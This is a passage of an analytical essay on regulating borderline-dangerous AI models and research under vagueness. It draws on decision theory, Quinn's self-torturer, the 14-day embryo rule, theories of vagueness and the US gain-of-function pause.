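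The developer runs no risk up to level 4. Each level after that adds a gain of 100 but has a one-in-three chance of being where the boundary lies, which adds an expected loss of about 333. The developer should therefore stop at level 4, which is worth 400. Continuing to level 5 would reduce the expected value to about 167, and continuing to level 7, where the damage is certain, would produce a loss of 300.

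The developer might be less sure where the boundary is without thinking it any higher or lower on average. The range in the table widens equally in both directions.

| Where the boundary may lie | Expected loss per level within the range | Best level to stop at | Expected value there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 7 | 333 | 4 | 400 |
| 2 to 9 | 143 | 2 | 200 |
| 0 to 11 | 91 | 9 | 82 |

At first, greater uncertainty does call for a wider margin, since the best stopping point moves down from level 4 to level 2. But once the range is more than ten levels wide, the expected loss from each further level falls below the gain of 100, and the advice reverses. No level is then certain to be safe, and because each further level adds an expected loss of only 91, the developer should go all the way to level 9, although the chance of having crossed the boundary by then is about 82%.

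The expected loss per level is the damage divided by the width of the range, so the advice reverses at the width where this equals the gain per level. With damage of 1,000 and a gain of 100 per level, that width is 10 levels. If crossing did 1,000,000 worth of damage, the range would have to be 10,000 levels wide. The advice will therefore nearly always be to stop at the bottom of the range for the catastrophes that people usually have in mind when they make the wider-margin argument. But the severity of the harm is what justifies stopping there. Someone who knows only that the boundary is very uncertain can't tell whether to stop sooner or carry on.

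A defender of precaution could object that the example assumes too much knowledge. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) describes a general view that the precautionary principle does not apply where people can make precise quantitative predictions, and a developer with no idea where the boundary lay could not call every position equally likely. Under maximin, which needs no probabilities, the developer would stop at level 4 in the first row and level 2 in the second, and would build nothing in the third. More uncertainty therefore keeps widening the margin until it takes up the whole scale. At that point, however, one of Gardiner's conditions is hard to meet, because the cautious option yields no gains and people are likely to care about the gains they would give up.

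### Hidden boundaries and vague words

This example involves empirical uncertainty rather than vagueness, because the boundary is sharp but the developer does not know where it is. A test that located the boundary would let the developer stop just below it, at level 5.5 on average, which would be worth 550. The developer should therefore be willing to pay up to 150 for the test in the first row and 350 in the second. No such test exists for the ten specialists, who accept the same test results and still disagree over the word "dangerous".

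Some hazards do have hidden boundaries. A lake may absorb pollution for years with little visible effect until its fish suddenly die, and an AI model may be unable to copy itself onto another computer until a small improvement enables it to. In both cases, a regulator can have good reason to keep a safety margin and can explain that reason without using the word "dangerous".

The example does not fit "dangerous" even if, as some philosophers believe, every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover. In the example, the developer loses 1,000 because something happens in the world at the boundary. Suppose that "dangerous" begins to apply at exactly level 5.3. If ability rises smoothly, a model at level 5.4 will break into only slightly more networks than a model at level 5.2. Crossing the word's boundary causes no damage in itself, so there is no reason to keep away from it.

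If harm grows gradually, the developer can weigh the added damage of each further level against its added benefit, and the result doesn't depend on where people start applying the term. The wider-margin argument therefore needs evidence that harm jumps at some point. Vagueness doesn't provide that evidence, and may even be slight evidence against a jump, since a sudden increase in harm would often give people an obvious place to draw the line.

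Vagueness and hidden boundaries may still occur together. Officials may be unable to say what makes an AI system dangerous because they do not understand how it would cause harm, and people who do not understand a mechanism can easily miss a threshold in it. Their ignorance would then justify the wider margin, and research that reduced their ignorance could justify a narrower one, even if the word "dangerous" remained as vague as before.

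### The self-torturer

Gradual harm poses a different danger. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a man who wears a device that passes electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting and collect $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week it seems sensible to take the money. By the end he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to zero.

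Quinn thought most people resemble this man in some way. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes a passage in which he pointed out that one more bite of food gives pleasure and won't make anyone look fatter, but a great many bites will.

The settings form a sorites series, like the 1,001 models that ran from harmless to dangerous, because "bearable pain" has no sharp boundary. But the man's problem is practical. Even if he declines to say where bearable pain ends, as a speaker might with heaps, he must still either turn the dial this week or leave it. Standard theories of rational choice do not help him much, since they require preferences to be transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers B to A and C to B must prefer C to A. He prefers each setting to the one below it, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do* (2009) reports on a seminar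 where Sergio Tenenbaum presented a paper, written with Diana Raffman, that connects the puzzle to vagueness and planning.

One could deny that the steps are harmless. If $10 million does not make up for the final agony, then the average turn of the dial does more than $10,000 worth of harm, whether or not the man can feel it. On this view, he misjudges the harm by comparing neighbouring settings and should compare settings that are far apart. That seems good advice for many real hazards, where scientists can estimate a small contribution that nobody would notice. But it does not give the man an exact place to stop, because his comparisons between distant settings are also rough.

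Chrisoula Andreou applied the puzzle to pollution in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005). She argued that environmental damage can happen even without the conflict it often involves, in which each polluter keeps the benefit and others bear most of the burden. One person, or a group that acts as one, can follow understandable preferences through many negligible steps to a result it never wanted. A treaty that made all countries share the burden fairly would not prevent this. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) illustrates the temptation with a case from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who imagined driving a gas-guzzling car for fun. The drive gives some pleasure and normally does no meaningful harm by itself.

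A regulator who compares each new model only with the last one approved is in much the same position, even without rival companies or countries. The puzzle is therefore a good reason to judge a series as a whole, but a weaker reason to stop well short. The man is better off accepting the first few payments, which do him almost no harm, and he needs a stopping point mainly to avoid reaching the far end.

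### Fixing a line in advance

Quinn's remedy was for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point beforehand and keep to it. Suppose he picks 150. The obvious objection is that the choice is arbitrary. When he reaches 150 he will prefer 151, and he can find nothing special about 150 that would justify giving up another $10,000. The University of Reading piece observes that people's reasons for choosing a particular number are often too vague to rule out a slightly higher or lower one. But if he moves to 151 for that reason, he will have the same reason to move to 152.

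*The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) considers three approaches to the puzzle, one of which focuses on when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. A sensible test might be whether the reason for moving the stopping point would justify the next move equally well. If a doctor tells the man that the current is less harmful than he believed, he has a reason to pick a new stopping point, but once he has done so, the news gives him no reason to move it again. "One more setting makes no difference" would justify every further move, so he should ignore it.

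Legislators chose the 14-day limit on embryo research in this way. An embryo develops continuously, and people who think it gradually gains moral importance cannot name the hour at which experiments on it become wrong. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the limit in 1984, six years after the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born, as the law firm Bristows' *Human embryo research* recounts. Parliament adopted it in 1990. Researchers must stop 14 days after fertilisation or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The streak is a band of cells that marks the future axis of the body.

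Warnock admitted that the number was arbitrary but denied that the committee had drawn it "out of a hat", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026). She said that a clear limit was necessary and that "everyone can count up to 14". This seems a good answer. The committee's moral and biological reasons could pick out a rough period, and it made sense to choose a number within it that inspectors could check. Even if 15 would have worked equally well, that is not a reason to change the limit.

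The limit has lasted for more than 30 years in Britain, but this may be weak evidence that arbitrary lines hold well. For much of that time it restricted scientists little, because they could not keep embryos alive long enough to reach it. The HFEA, the British fertility regulator, says that researchers are increasingly able to sustain embryos beyond 14 days. It has recommended extending the limit to 28 days, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics is reviewing the rule and planned to publish its conclusions in autumn 2026, according to its *14-Day Rule Public Dialogue Oversight Group Minutes* (2026). In December 2026 its *Public dialogue* page still described the 14-day limit as the current rule.

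Dutch legislators recently kept their 14-day limit on embryo research while relaxing other restrictions. On 10 November 2026 the Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research into infertility and hereditary illness (Darroch, 2026, *Senators back plan to cultivate embryos for scientific research*). Until then they could use only embryos left over from fertility treatment. According to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026), researchers may keep the new embryos for at most 14 days and may not implant them. The Health Council of the Netherlands had advised raising the limit to 28 days.

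The case for extending the limit to 28 days may pass the test for moving a line. Its supporters call the period from day 14 to day 28 a "black box" because scientists know very little about it, and they hope that studying it would help explain miscarriages and congenital disorders. Scientists can study later stages in tissue that women donate after ending a pregnancy, so this reason would not automatically justify extending the limit to day 42. Opponents can still reject the extension on moral grounds, but they would be wrong to treat it as just another incremental step.

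A fixed line can also produce a wider margin than regulators intended, if they set it well short of a danger and cautious researchers then stop well short of the line. The Progress Educational Trust, which campaigns for the longer limit, claims that the present one discourages scientists from projects that even approach 14 days, because permission and funding are harder to get. The claim is plausible, though the charity has an interest in the matter.

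Regulators also cannot remove all doubt by drawing the line lower, because the range of borderline cases has no sharp beginning either. If a regulator tried to stop before the first model that anyone could call borderline, people could disagree about which model that was, and the same argument would justify a second margin below the first. At some point the regulator has to pick a number and accept that nearby numbers would have been about as good.

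### The risks of precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked the assumption that caution is the safer choice. In *Precautions & nature*, he considered weak versions of the precautionary principle, including the Rio wording, sensible. He rejected the strong version, which requires officials to avoid any step that creates a risk of harm. He argued that because regulation creates risks too, the strong version ends up "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". A ban on studying embryos after 14 days may delay treatments for infertility, and a regulator who holds back an AI model may keep chemists from using it to find a drug.

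An example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (1997) shows how hard it can be to identify the cautious option. A lake seems to be dying, and nobody fully understands why. Officials could add iron acetate, which would harm the land animals that drink from the lake. Hansson valued that harm at −5 and the death of the lake at −12. Some scientists think the treatment would save the lake, others that the lake will recover by itself, and others that it will die regardless. Maximin, which selects the option with the least bad worst result, favours doing nothing, because the worst result is then −12, compared with −17 if officials treat the lake and it dies anyway. Minimax regret, which compares each result with the best one available in the same circumstances, favours treatment, because treating the lake can fall short of the best result by at most 5, and doing nothing by as much as 7. Hansson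 thought the precautionary choice was to leave the lake alone, but other writers have defended minimax regret as the better reading of the precautionary principle.

Steel's requirement of consistency is a reply to Sunstein. The strong version defeats itself because any risk triggers it, and every option has some conceivable risk. Officials can avoid this if, for instance, they act only against catastrophes for which scientists can describe a credible mechanism. The threat from a model that could help someone spread a lethal virus might qualify, while the ordinary drawbacks of delaying its release would not, so the principle would recommend delay without also forbidding it. If the delay could itself lead to a catastrophe, perhaps because doctors needed the model during an epidemic, officials would have to demand stronger evidence until only one of the two threats qualified. When the evidence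 for both is equally good, no evidence requirement can separate them, and officials have to compare the options in some other way.

So Sunstein's objection counts against treating a wider margin as automatically safer, but it does not rule out precaution. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* describes precaution as a "continuous variable" that involves trade-offs between risks, so officials have to justify each increase in precaution as well as the decision to take precautions at all. In the invented example with a boundary between levels 4 and 7, a regulator who moved the stopping point from 4 to 3 for extra safety would give up another 100 and prevent no damage.

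## How to decide about a borderline case

A third answer is that the vagueness of "dangerous" makes no difference to how much precaution a technology warrants. A regulator should compare the harm that a measure would probably prevent with what the measure costs, and the word plays no part in that comparison:

1. The reason to take a precaution is the harm that a technology may do, together with how likely that harm is.
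2. Once people have described the harm and its likelihood, calling the technology "dangerous" adds no information about either.
3. Therefore, a regulator can decide how much precaution to take without deciding whether the technology is dangerous.

Suppose the ten specialists expect the model to cause $40 million of damage in its first year, and the developer could prevent nearly all of it with a $25 million fix before release. The regulator should order the fix. All ten specialists can accept this, even though six call the model dangerous and four do not. They could also all agree to release the model unchanged if the fix cost $60 million.

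Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, then added together. A one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 billion of damage adds $100 million to expected harm, so unlikely catastrophes still count in the argument. When nobody can estimate the probabilities, officials need another rule, such as Gardiner's restricted version of maximin, but they can also apply that rule without using the word "dangerous".

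The argument works for the ten specialists' model if the regulator can judge that model on its own and everyone agrees on what counts as harm. But laws often have to cover many cases at once, and "harm" is also a vague word.

### One rule for many models

In an invented example, AI models are spread evenly along a capability scale, x, from 0 to 10. An unrestrained model does x² units of harm, so a model at level 3 does 9 units and a model at level 8 does 64. A precaution prevents all of a model's harm and costs k. People call models above level 7 dangerous and models below level 4 not dangerous, and those in between are borderline cases.

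If the regulator can decide separately for each model, it should take the precaution whenever x² is greater than k. When k is 25, it should take the precaution for every model above level 5. That level lies inside the borderline band, but the regulator doesn't need a definition of "dangerous" to find it.

Now suppose the law must cover every model in the band from 4 to 7 or none of them, perhaps because inspectors cannot measure capability finely enough to tell these models apart. The decision then depends on the average harm across the band, which is (4² + 4 × 7 + 7²) ÷ 3, or 31. The regulator should cover the band if k is below 31 and leave it out if k is above 31.

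Covering the band and leaving it out both lead to some mistakes. With k at 25 and one model per level on average, covering the band loses a total of 4.7 on models between levels 4 and 5, where preventing the harm costs more than the harm itself. Leaving the band out loses 22.7, because models between levels 5 and 7 go unrestrained. With k at 36, covering the band loses 21.3 and leaving it out loses 6.3. An unclear boundary is therefore a reason to regulate more widely when the precaution is cheap and more narrowly when it is expensive.

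The example also shows how much a better definition is worth. If the legislature could find a workable way to draw the line at level 5 when k is 25, it would avoid the loss of 4.7, so it should be willing to spend up to that much on drafting and testing. A sharper line is worth most, about 12.4, when k is 31 and the regulator has no reason to prefer covering the band to leaving it out. It is worth nothing when k is below 16 or above 49, because every borderline model should then be treated the same way.

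A vague word can also become important just because a legislature has used it. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, pointed out that even if morality contained no vague terms, people would still make promises, contracts and laws that do. In his example, a builder signs a contract to install a water main "safely", and what he owes then depends partly on a word with borderline cases. Similarly, a regulator legally required to stop "dangerous" models cannot drop the word, even if the legislature would have done better to write about expected harm.

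### When "harm" is vague too

The expected-harm argument assumes that people can describe the harm precisely, but "harm" has borderline cases too, as the gardener with the weed killer showed. Suppose criminals use the models in the example to trick people into paying fake bills. Investigators may know how much money each victim lost, how many hours they spent on the phone with their bank, and how long they worried, but still be unable to say how much an hour of worry adds to the harm.

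A precisification is one admissible way of making a vague term sharp. On the narrowest precisification of "harm", perhaps only money that victims never recover counts, and the harm a model does is x²/2. On the widest, victims' lost time and worry count heavily, and the harm is 2x². The average harm across the band ranges from 15.5 to 62. If k is 25, the regulator should leave the band out on the narrowest precisification and cover it on the widest.

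Judging each model separately does not remove the vagueness, because "harm" is vague too. With k at 25, the precaution is worth its cost above level 7.1 on the narrowest meaning of "harm" and above level 3.5 on the widest. Between those levels it is vague whether the precaution is warranted, even though the regulator never used the word "dangerous". Officials could count only unrecovered money as harm, but they would have to defend that choice to the victims who had worried for months.

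Even a simple moral theory may not give exact answers. Williams considered hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and pain matter, and saw no reason to believe that every outcome contains an exact amount of pleasure. Comparing different kinds of value adds another difficulty. In one of his examples, a donor can give a bag of goods to a charity for the homeless or to one for the arts. The donor may know precisely how much good each charity would do and still find no exact rate of exchange between a night's shelter and a child's painting lessons. A regulator who weighs losses from fraud against better access to medical advice has the same problem. The philosopher Ruth Chang denies that such hard comparisons are cases of indeterminacy, but she agrees that more information about the outcomes would not resolve them.

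However, some of these questions may only look unanswerable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the question of where a snake's tail begins, which one can answer by finding where the ribs end. Economists may be able to estimate what people would pay to avoid a month of worry, and this would rule out some precise definitions of "harm" even if it left others open.

### Sharp lines that nobody can find

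Philosophers disagree about whether theories of vagueness can help with the cases that remain. Silk quotes Stephen Schiffer's conclusion that such theories have "nothing to offer" on the problems vagueness raises in law, though most writers on the subject think otherwise. In the invented example, the theories make no difference when k is 10 or 70, because the regulator should do the same thing on every precisification, but they do make a difference for values of k in between.

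Epistemicists believe that vague words have sharp boundaries nobody can discover. According to Timothy Williamson, the best-known epistemicist, a word's boundary depends on how a whole community uses the word, and would shift if people used it even slightly differently. Someone who correctly guessed the exact point where "dangerous" begins to apply would be right only by luck, and so would not know where that point is. In *Knowledge within the margin for error* (2007), Williamson defended this explanation against Roy Sorensen, another epistemicist, who thinks our ignorance arises because nothing in the world makes a borderline statement true or false.

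Epistemicists think vague terms have sharp boundaries. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, thought they had to make this credible and explain why nobody can locate the boundaries. If they are right that doubt about a borderline case is ordinary ignorance, officials can treat it like any other uncertainty.

Suppose for simplicity that "harm" has only three precisifications, which put the average harm across the band at 15.5, 31 and 62. A regulator who thinks each is equally likely to be correct would expect an average harm of about 36.2 and would cover the band whenever k is lower than that. This differs from ordinary uncertainty only in that the regulator should not pay for research into which precisification is correct, because nobody can find out.

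Even so, epistemicism does not determine how likely each precisification is. If the regulator gives the middle one twice the weight of each of the others, the expected harm falls to 34.9. That is below k, which is 35, so the advice changes from covering the band to leaving it out.

Williams raised the further problem of whether doubt about applying a vague description is uncertainty about facts or about values. Many philosophers think that people should weigh uncertainty about facts but disagree over whether to weigh uncertainty about values. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if the description applies to it and 0 if it does not, and someone is evenly divided about whether it applies. If the doubt is about a fact, the outcome has an expected value of 0.5, and an alternative worth 0.8 is better. Williams thought people should set aside uncertainty about values. If the doubt is of that kind, the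 outcome is worth either 1 or 0, and the person cannot know whether to prefer the alternative. Williams was inclined to treat the doubt as factual but knew of no compelling argument for doing so.

He also doubted that Williamson's explanation works for moral words. The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where people apply the word "permissible" according to different principles from ours. Visitors from Earth would think that the inhabitants held different moral views, not that their word had a different meaning. If so, the boundary of "permissible" does not move when people use the word differently, and Williamson cannot use such movement to explain why nobody can find the boundary. The objection is weaker for "dangerous", whose meaning in a statute may well follow ordinary usage. But it seems to apply to whether a precaution is morally warranted,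 which is the question the regulator has to answer.

### Truth on every precisification

Supervaluationists deny that there is a hidden boundary. Fine (1975) argues in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* that a vague sentence is true, very roughly, only if it is true on every way of making it completely precise. It is false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise it is neither. To show how a sentence can be neither, Fine invented the word "nice". A number is nice if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. Nobody has settled whether 14 is nice, and studying the number further would not help.

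The claim that the regulator should cover the borderline band is true when k is 10 and false when k is 70. When k is 25 or 35, it is neither, so a supervaluationist can't tell the regulator what to do at these costs just by working out what is true.

The view still helps keep decisions consistent with each other. Fine imagined a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both unsettled, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no precisification applies both words to the same blob. Similarly, on every precisification, if a model at level 5 warrants the precaution, so does a model at level 6. So the regulator may be unable to say at which level the precaution should start, but it would clearly be wrong to restrain the weaker model and release the stronger one.

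Supervaluationism can also rule out options. Suppose a lighter measure costs 7 and prevents half of each model's harm. The average harm it prevents ranges from 7.75 to 31 across the band, so it is worth taking on every precisification. With k at 25, supervaluationism doesn't settle whether the regulator should take the full precaution or the lighter one, but doing nothing is definitely wrong.

Legislators can sometimes avoid the problem by how they word a rule. Williams illustrated this with the bowerbird, which collects blue objects. Suppose the bird can get either one clearly blue object or two borderline ones. If the rule is to have as many blue things as possible, the right choice is unsettled. But suppose the rule is to have as many things as possible for which the statement "this is blue" is true. On a theory that treats borderline statements as untrue, the borderline objects don't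 count, so the bird should take the clearly blue one.

A statute can work in the same way. A borderline model may go ahead under a rule that stops a model only if it is true that the model is dangerous, but it must wait under a rule that releases a model only if it is true that the model is not dangerous. In choosing between these rules, the legislature decides whether the public or the developer should bear the losses from borderline cases. This differs from assigning the burden of proof, because the developer of a borderline model could not meet that burden with better tests. The legislature can decide by comparing the losses from the precaution with the average harm across the band, at least where the precisifications of "harm" lead to the same verdict.

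### Degrees of truth

Degree theorists allow statements to be partly true. If a model is a borderline case, "this model is dangerous" might be true to degree 0.6, where 1 is completely true and 0 is completely false. On this view, Williams's bowerbird should choose two objects that are each blue to degree 0.6 over one clearly blue object, because together they count as 1.2 blue objects. If each is blue only to degree 0.4, they count as 0.8, and the bird should choose the clearly blue object.

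Fine's blob is a problem for older versions of the theory. Their usual rule gives a conjunction (two statements joined by "and") the degree of its less true part. If "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each true to degree 0.5, then so is "the blob is pink and red", which ought to be plainly false. Dorothy Edgington's theory avoids this. In *The philosophical problem of vagueness* (2001), she started from the natural thought that one colour shades gradually into the next, with no point where the change happens. In her theory, a statement's "verity" is how close it is to clear truth. As Decock and Douven (2017) explain, verities follow the rules of probability, so a conjunction can have a verity of zero even when each part has a verity of 0.5.

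A verity is not the chance that a statement will turn out to be true, since there may be nothing left to find out. Edgington also denied that verities are extra truth-values alongside "true" and "false", though *Verities and truth-values* argues that her case depends on a particular conception of truth. If officials may still use verities as they use probabilities, they should average over the precisifications. They will then reach the same decisions as an epistemicist who uses the same weights.

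Williams suggested that degree theorists instead choose whichever option it is truest to call permissible. This rule can disagree with averaging, as it does when k is 35 and the three precisifications have equal weight. Leaving the band out is better on two of them and covering it is better only on the widest, so a regulator following Williams's rule would leave it out. But this would lose 27 per model on the widest precisification, while covering the band would lose only 19.5 on the narrowest and 4 on the middle one. A regulator who averaged would take the sizes of these losses into account and cover the band, because 27 is more than 19.5 and 4 combined.

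| Cost k | Precisifications that favour covering the band | Averaging with equal weights | Choosing the option that is most truly permissible | Supervaluationism alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All three | Cover | Cover | Cover |
| 25 | Middle and widest | Cover | Cover | Unsettled |
| 35 | Widest | Cover | Leave out | Unsettled |
| 70 | None | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |

Williams acknowledged that the equivalent of his rule gives bad advice under ordinary uncertainty. For example, a doctor should not choose the drug most likely to be best if it also has a substantial chance of killing the patient. The rule seems to give bad advice about vague harms too, because a regulator has to consider how much is at stake as well as how many precisifications favour each option.

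### Making a decision and keeping to it

A regulator who accepts supervaluationism still has to act when the right decision is unsettled. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams, 2014) uses a case adapted from Peter van Inwagen to address this problem. Alpha is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet, which will alter him so thoroughly that there is no fact about whether Omega, the person who comes out, is Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself. A broker offers to pay Omega thousands of dollars if Alpha invests $100 now, but Alpha could instead spend the $100 on a last party.

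Williams gave the outcomes numerical values. If Alpha is Omega, investing is worth 100 and the party 10. If he is not, investing is worth −100 and the party −90. If the machine gave Alpha an even chance of survival, investing would have an expected value of 0 and the party −40, so Alpha should invest. But in the Cabinet there is no probability of survival to use in the calculation, because there is no undiscovered fact about whether Alpha survives.

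Caprice, a rule Williams discussed, permits any option that is best on at least one precisification, so Alpha may either invest or hold the party. But suppose he invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back if he cancels the deal. Cancelling is best if Alpha is not Omega, so Caprice seems to permit it. Alpha would then have lost $50. Whether or not he is Omega, that is worse than if he had held the party instead of investing. Williams concluded that Alpha's later choices have to fit a precisification that also supports his earlier ones.

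Regulators can make the same mistake. Suppose an agency uses a broad precisification of "harm" to require a developer to build an expensive containment system, then switches to a narrow one before the system works, and the developer abandons it. The developer has spent the money without making anyone safer. Sticking to either precisification would have been better, however one defines harm.

Williams preferred an account he called "mind-making", under which Alpha should judge the question one way and resolve to treat similar cases alike. Anyone who criticised the choice would have to take the opposite side on a question that has no settled answer. A neutral observer therefore cannot criticise Alpha, even though it remains unsettled whether he chose correctly. Williams thought the account also suited indeterminacy in law, and it describes rather well what a regulator does when it publishes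 a decision on a borderline model and follows it as a precedent.

*Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* raises objections to Williams's theory in defending the view that rationality never essentially requires consistency over time. If that view is correct, Alpha may not have to stick to the choice he made yesterday. But a public agency has other reasons to be consistent. Developers with equivalent models can reasonably expect the same treatment, and they need to know what the agency will require before they spend money. These reasons also count against Randomize, another rule in Williams's paper, under which the agency would choose an option at random, with each option's probability equal to the share of precisifications that favour it.

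An arbitrary judgement is still uncomfortable, because the person who made it could easily have gone the other way. Williams thought that good agents avoid such judgements when they can. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, he imagined that he had promised to bring the bowerbird something blue and had to choose between a clearly blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. The sensible choice is the spoon. Similarly, if two measures cost about the same and one is warranted on every precisification, officials should choose that one.

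A stricter proposal would extend precaution to vagueness itself. Some philosophers think that if it is wrong to cause something, it is also wrong to risk causing it. Williams noted that one could go further and forbid even borderline cases of wrongdoing. But when k is 25, covering the band is a borderline case of unjustifiably burdening developers, and leaving it out is a borderline case of unjustifiably exposing the public to risk. If both are forbidden, the regulator has no permissible option. Williams rejected other theories for the same reason, since advice to do neither of two things is useless to someone who must do one.

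MacFarlane offers another way to understand the specialists' disagreement. On his account, someone who classifies a borderline case is proposing a way to use the word, rather than reporting a fact that others have missed. The six specialists who call the model dangerous are then proposing a threshold low enough to include it. The regulator can judge that proposal by its consequences, for instance by whether the resulting rule would prevent more harm than it causes. This works less well for the word "harm" itself, because officials cannot measure how much harm a rule prevents until they have decided which losses count. That decision is political, and they should make it openly.

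### Borderline cases of borderline cases

The band from 4 to 7 had exact edges in the invented example, but a real range of borderline cases has no sharp beginning, as a regulator who kept lowering the line would find. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. It is awkward for anyone who adds a third category to avoid a sharp line between "dangerous" and "not dangerous" because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the third category needs boundaries of its own, and so would a fourth or fifth. Degrees of truth have a similar difficulty, since they imply a sharp line between statements that are true to degree 0.6 and those that are very slightly truer.

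Some philosophers deny that higher-order vagueness exists. They point out that ordinary speakers don't talk about borderline cases of borderline cases. Defenders of the idea reply that people avoid such expressions because they are confusing, which doesn't make them meaningless.

If the edges are unclear, the regulator cannot be sure that 31 is the right average for the band. Suppose the lower edge could reasonably lie anywhere from 3.5 to 4.5 and the upper edge anywhere from 6.5 to 7.5, with harm fixed at x². The average harm would lie between 25.75 and 36.75. A regulator facing a cost of 25 should cover the band wherever its edges are, and one facing a cost of 40 should leave it out. The exact position of the edges affects the decision only when the cost falls between the two averages.

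It can also be unclear which precisifications of "harm" are admissible. If the narrowest one counts half of x², a precaution costing 15 is worth taking on every precisification, because it prevents an average of at least 15.5. If someone could reasonably count only 45% of x², the lowest average would be just under 14, and it would be unsettled whether the precaution was warranted. Officials who claim that their decision holds on every reasonable view of harm should therefore check whether it also holds on a slightly narrower one. If it holds well beyond the limit of what is reasonable, they do not need to find that limit exactly.

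### Birch's sentience candidates

Officials can sometimes leave a difficult question open and create a category for deciding what to do in the meantime. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has proposed this for sentience, the capacity to have good or bad feelings. Disagreement persists about whether some beings are sentient, including invertebrates, people who are unresponsive after a brain injury, and AI systems. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) would replace the question "Is it sentient?" with whether the being is "a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither".

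A being is a sentience candidate if there is evidence of a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if that evidence is good enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions. A being that falls short of this is an investigation priority if further research might change its status and human activity affects it in ways that could then call for precautions. Classifying a being as a sentience candidate does not automatically lead to a ban. Birch's principle in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) is that "our precautions should be proportionate to the identified risks".

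Birch was mainly concerned with empirical and theoretical uncertainty, but his approach is useful for vague categories too. It still relies on vague terms, since "realistic possibility" and "irresponsible" have borderline cases of their own, though their vagueness may do less damage. If officials in the invented example asked directly whether a model warranted the precaution, their hardest cases would be those where the model's harm was close to the precaution's cost, k. With k at 25 and harm fixed at x², a wrong decision about a model at level 5.2 loses only about 2. The borderline cases of "dangerous" extend to level 7, where wrongly leaving a model unrestrained loses 24.

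This advantage depends on officials agreeing about how cautious to be. In a commentary on Birch's book, Zuradzki asked for a clearer distinction between competing forms of risk aversion, because they have different policy implications. An official who minimises expected harm and one who tries to avoid the worst outcome could agree that an animal is a sentience candidate but disagree about how much farmers should spend to protect it.

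## Dual-use research and tools

The ten specialists could not agree on whether their model was dangerous, but some things are clearly both dangerous and useful. Morphine relieves severe pain, but an overdose can kill. A sharper definition of "medicine" or "poison" would not help anyone regulate it, because it is clearly both. People call research and tools of this kind dual-use.

### Two meanings of "dual-use"

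Export-control officials use "dual-use" for goods, software and know-how that have both civil and military uses, such as machine tools that can shape parts for cars or for missiles. In the life sciences, it means research that people could use for good or for harm. A vaccine that an army develops for its soldiers has a military use but hurts nobody, while a fraudster who clones a pensioner's voice does harm with no military use. An official who calls an AI model dual-use may therefore be worried about foreign armies or about criminals, and an export licence would not stop a criminal at home.

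Officials can remove this ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend. The conflict between good and harmful uses is harder to resolve, and it isn't vagueness either. People may be sure that something is both useful and dangerous and still not know what to do.

The best-known example is research on the H5N1 bird flu virus. In 2011, news spread that scientists in two projects funded by the National Institutes of Health had altered the virus so that it could pass between mammals. At the time, it was estimated to kill about 60% of the people who caught it. Supporters say such experiments help scientists anticipate how a virus will change and prepare vaccines, while opponents fear that an altered virus could escape or be misused. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), some researchers doubt that an assessment of risks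 and benefits can settle the matter, because data are missing, the answer depends on guesses about the future, and people tolerate different amounts of risk. Defining the experiments better would not solve any of these problems.

People could misuse almost any biological knowledge, so a rule against all dual-use research would cover most of the field. US officials have therefore limited their rules to research "of concern", or to results that are "likely", "significant" or "dangerous". These terms make the rules vague because they all have borderline cases.

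### The 2014 pause and the 2017 framework

Geneticists call any mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger ability a "gain of function," and such mutations often occur in nature. In policy debates since 2011, the phrase has usually meant experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful.

In October 2014, the White House paused federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. According to CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*, the pause covered research that made any of these viruses more pathogenic or helped it spread among mammals through respiratory droplets. Its scope therefore depended on both the kind of virus and what the work would do to it. Newsday reported that studies of naturally occurring strains could generally continue.

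Institutions still could not easily tell which of their projects had to stop. The NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, naming the work it believed the pause covered, and then sent some of those institutions clarifying letters. It later exempted several projects, including work on animal models of MERS that researchers needed to test treatments. The Congressional Research Service could not determine with certainty which of 36 initial projects the government ultimately paused.

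People argued for years about whether the pause should have covered an NIH-funded study in which researchers altered a bat coronavirus and found that the result could infect human cells. Some argued that it should not have, because the original virus could also infect human cells and so the researchers had not enhanced its transmissibility. The NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the framework that followed it applied. "Enhance" can mean giving a virus a new ability or strengthening one it already has, so officials could have prevented some of the argument by stating the baseline, though how much strengthening counts would still have been vague.

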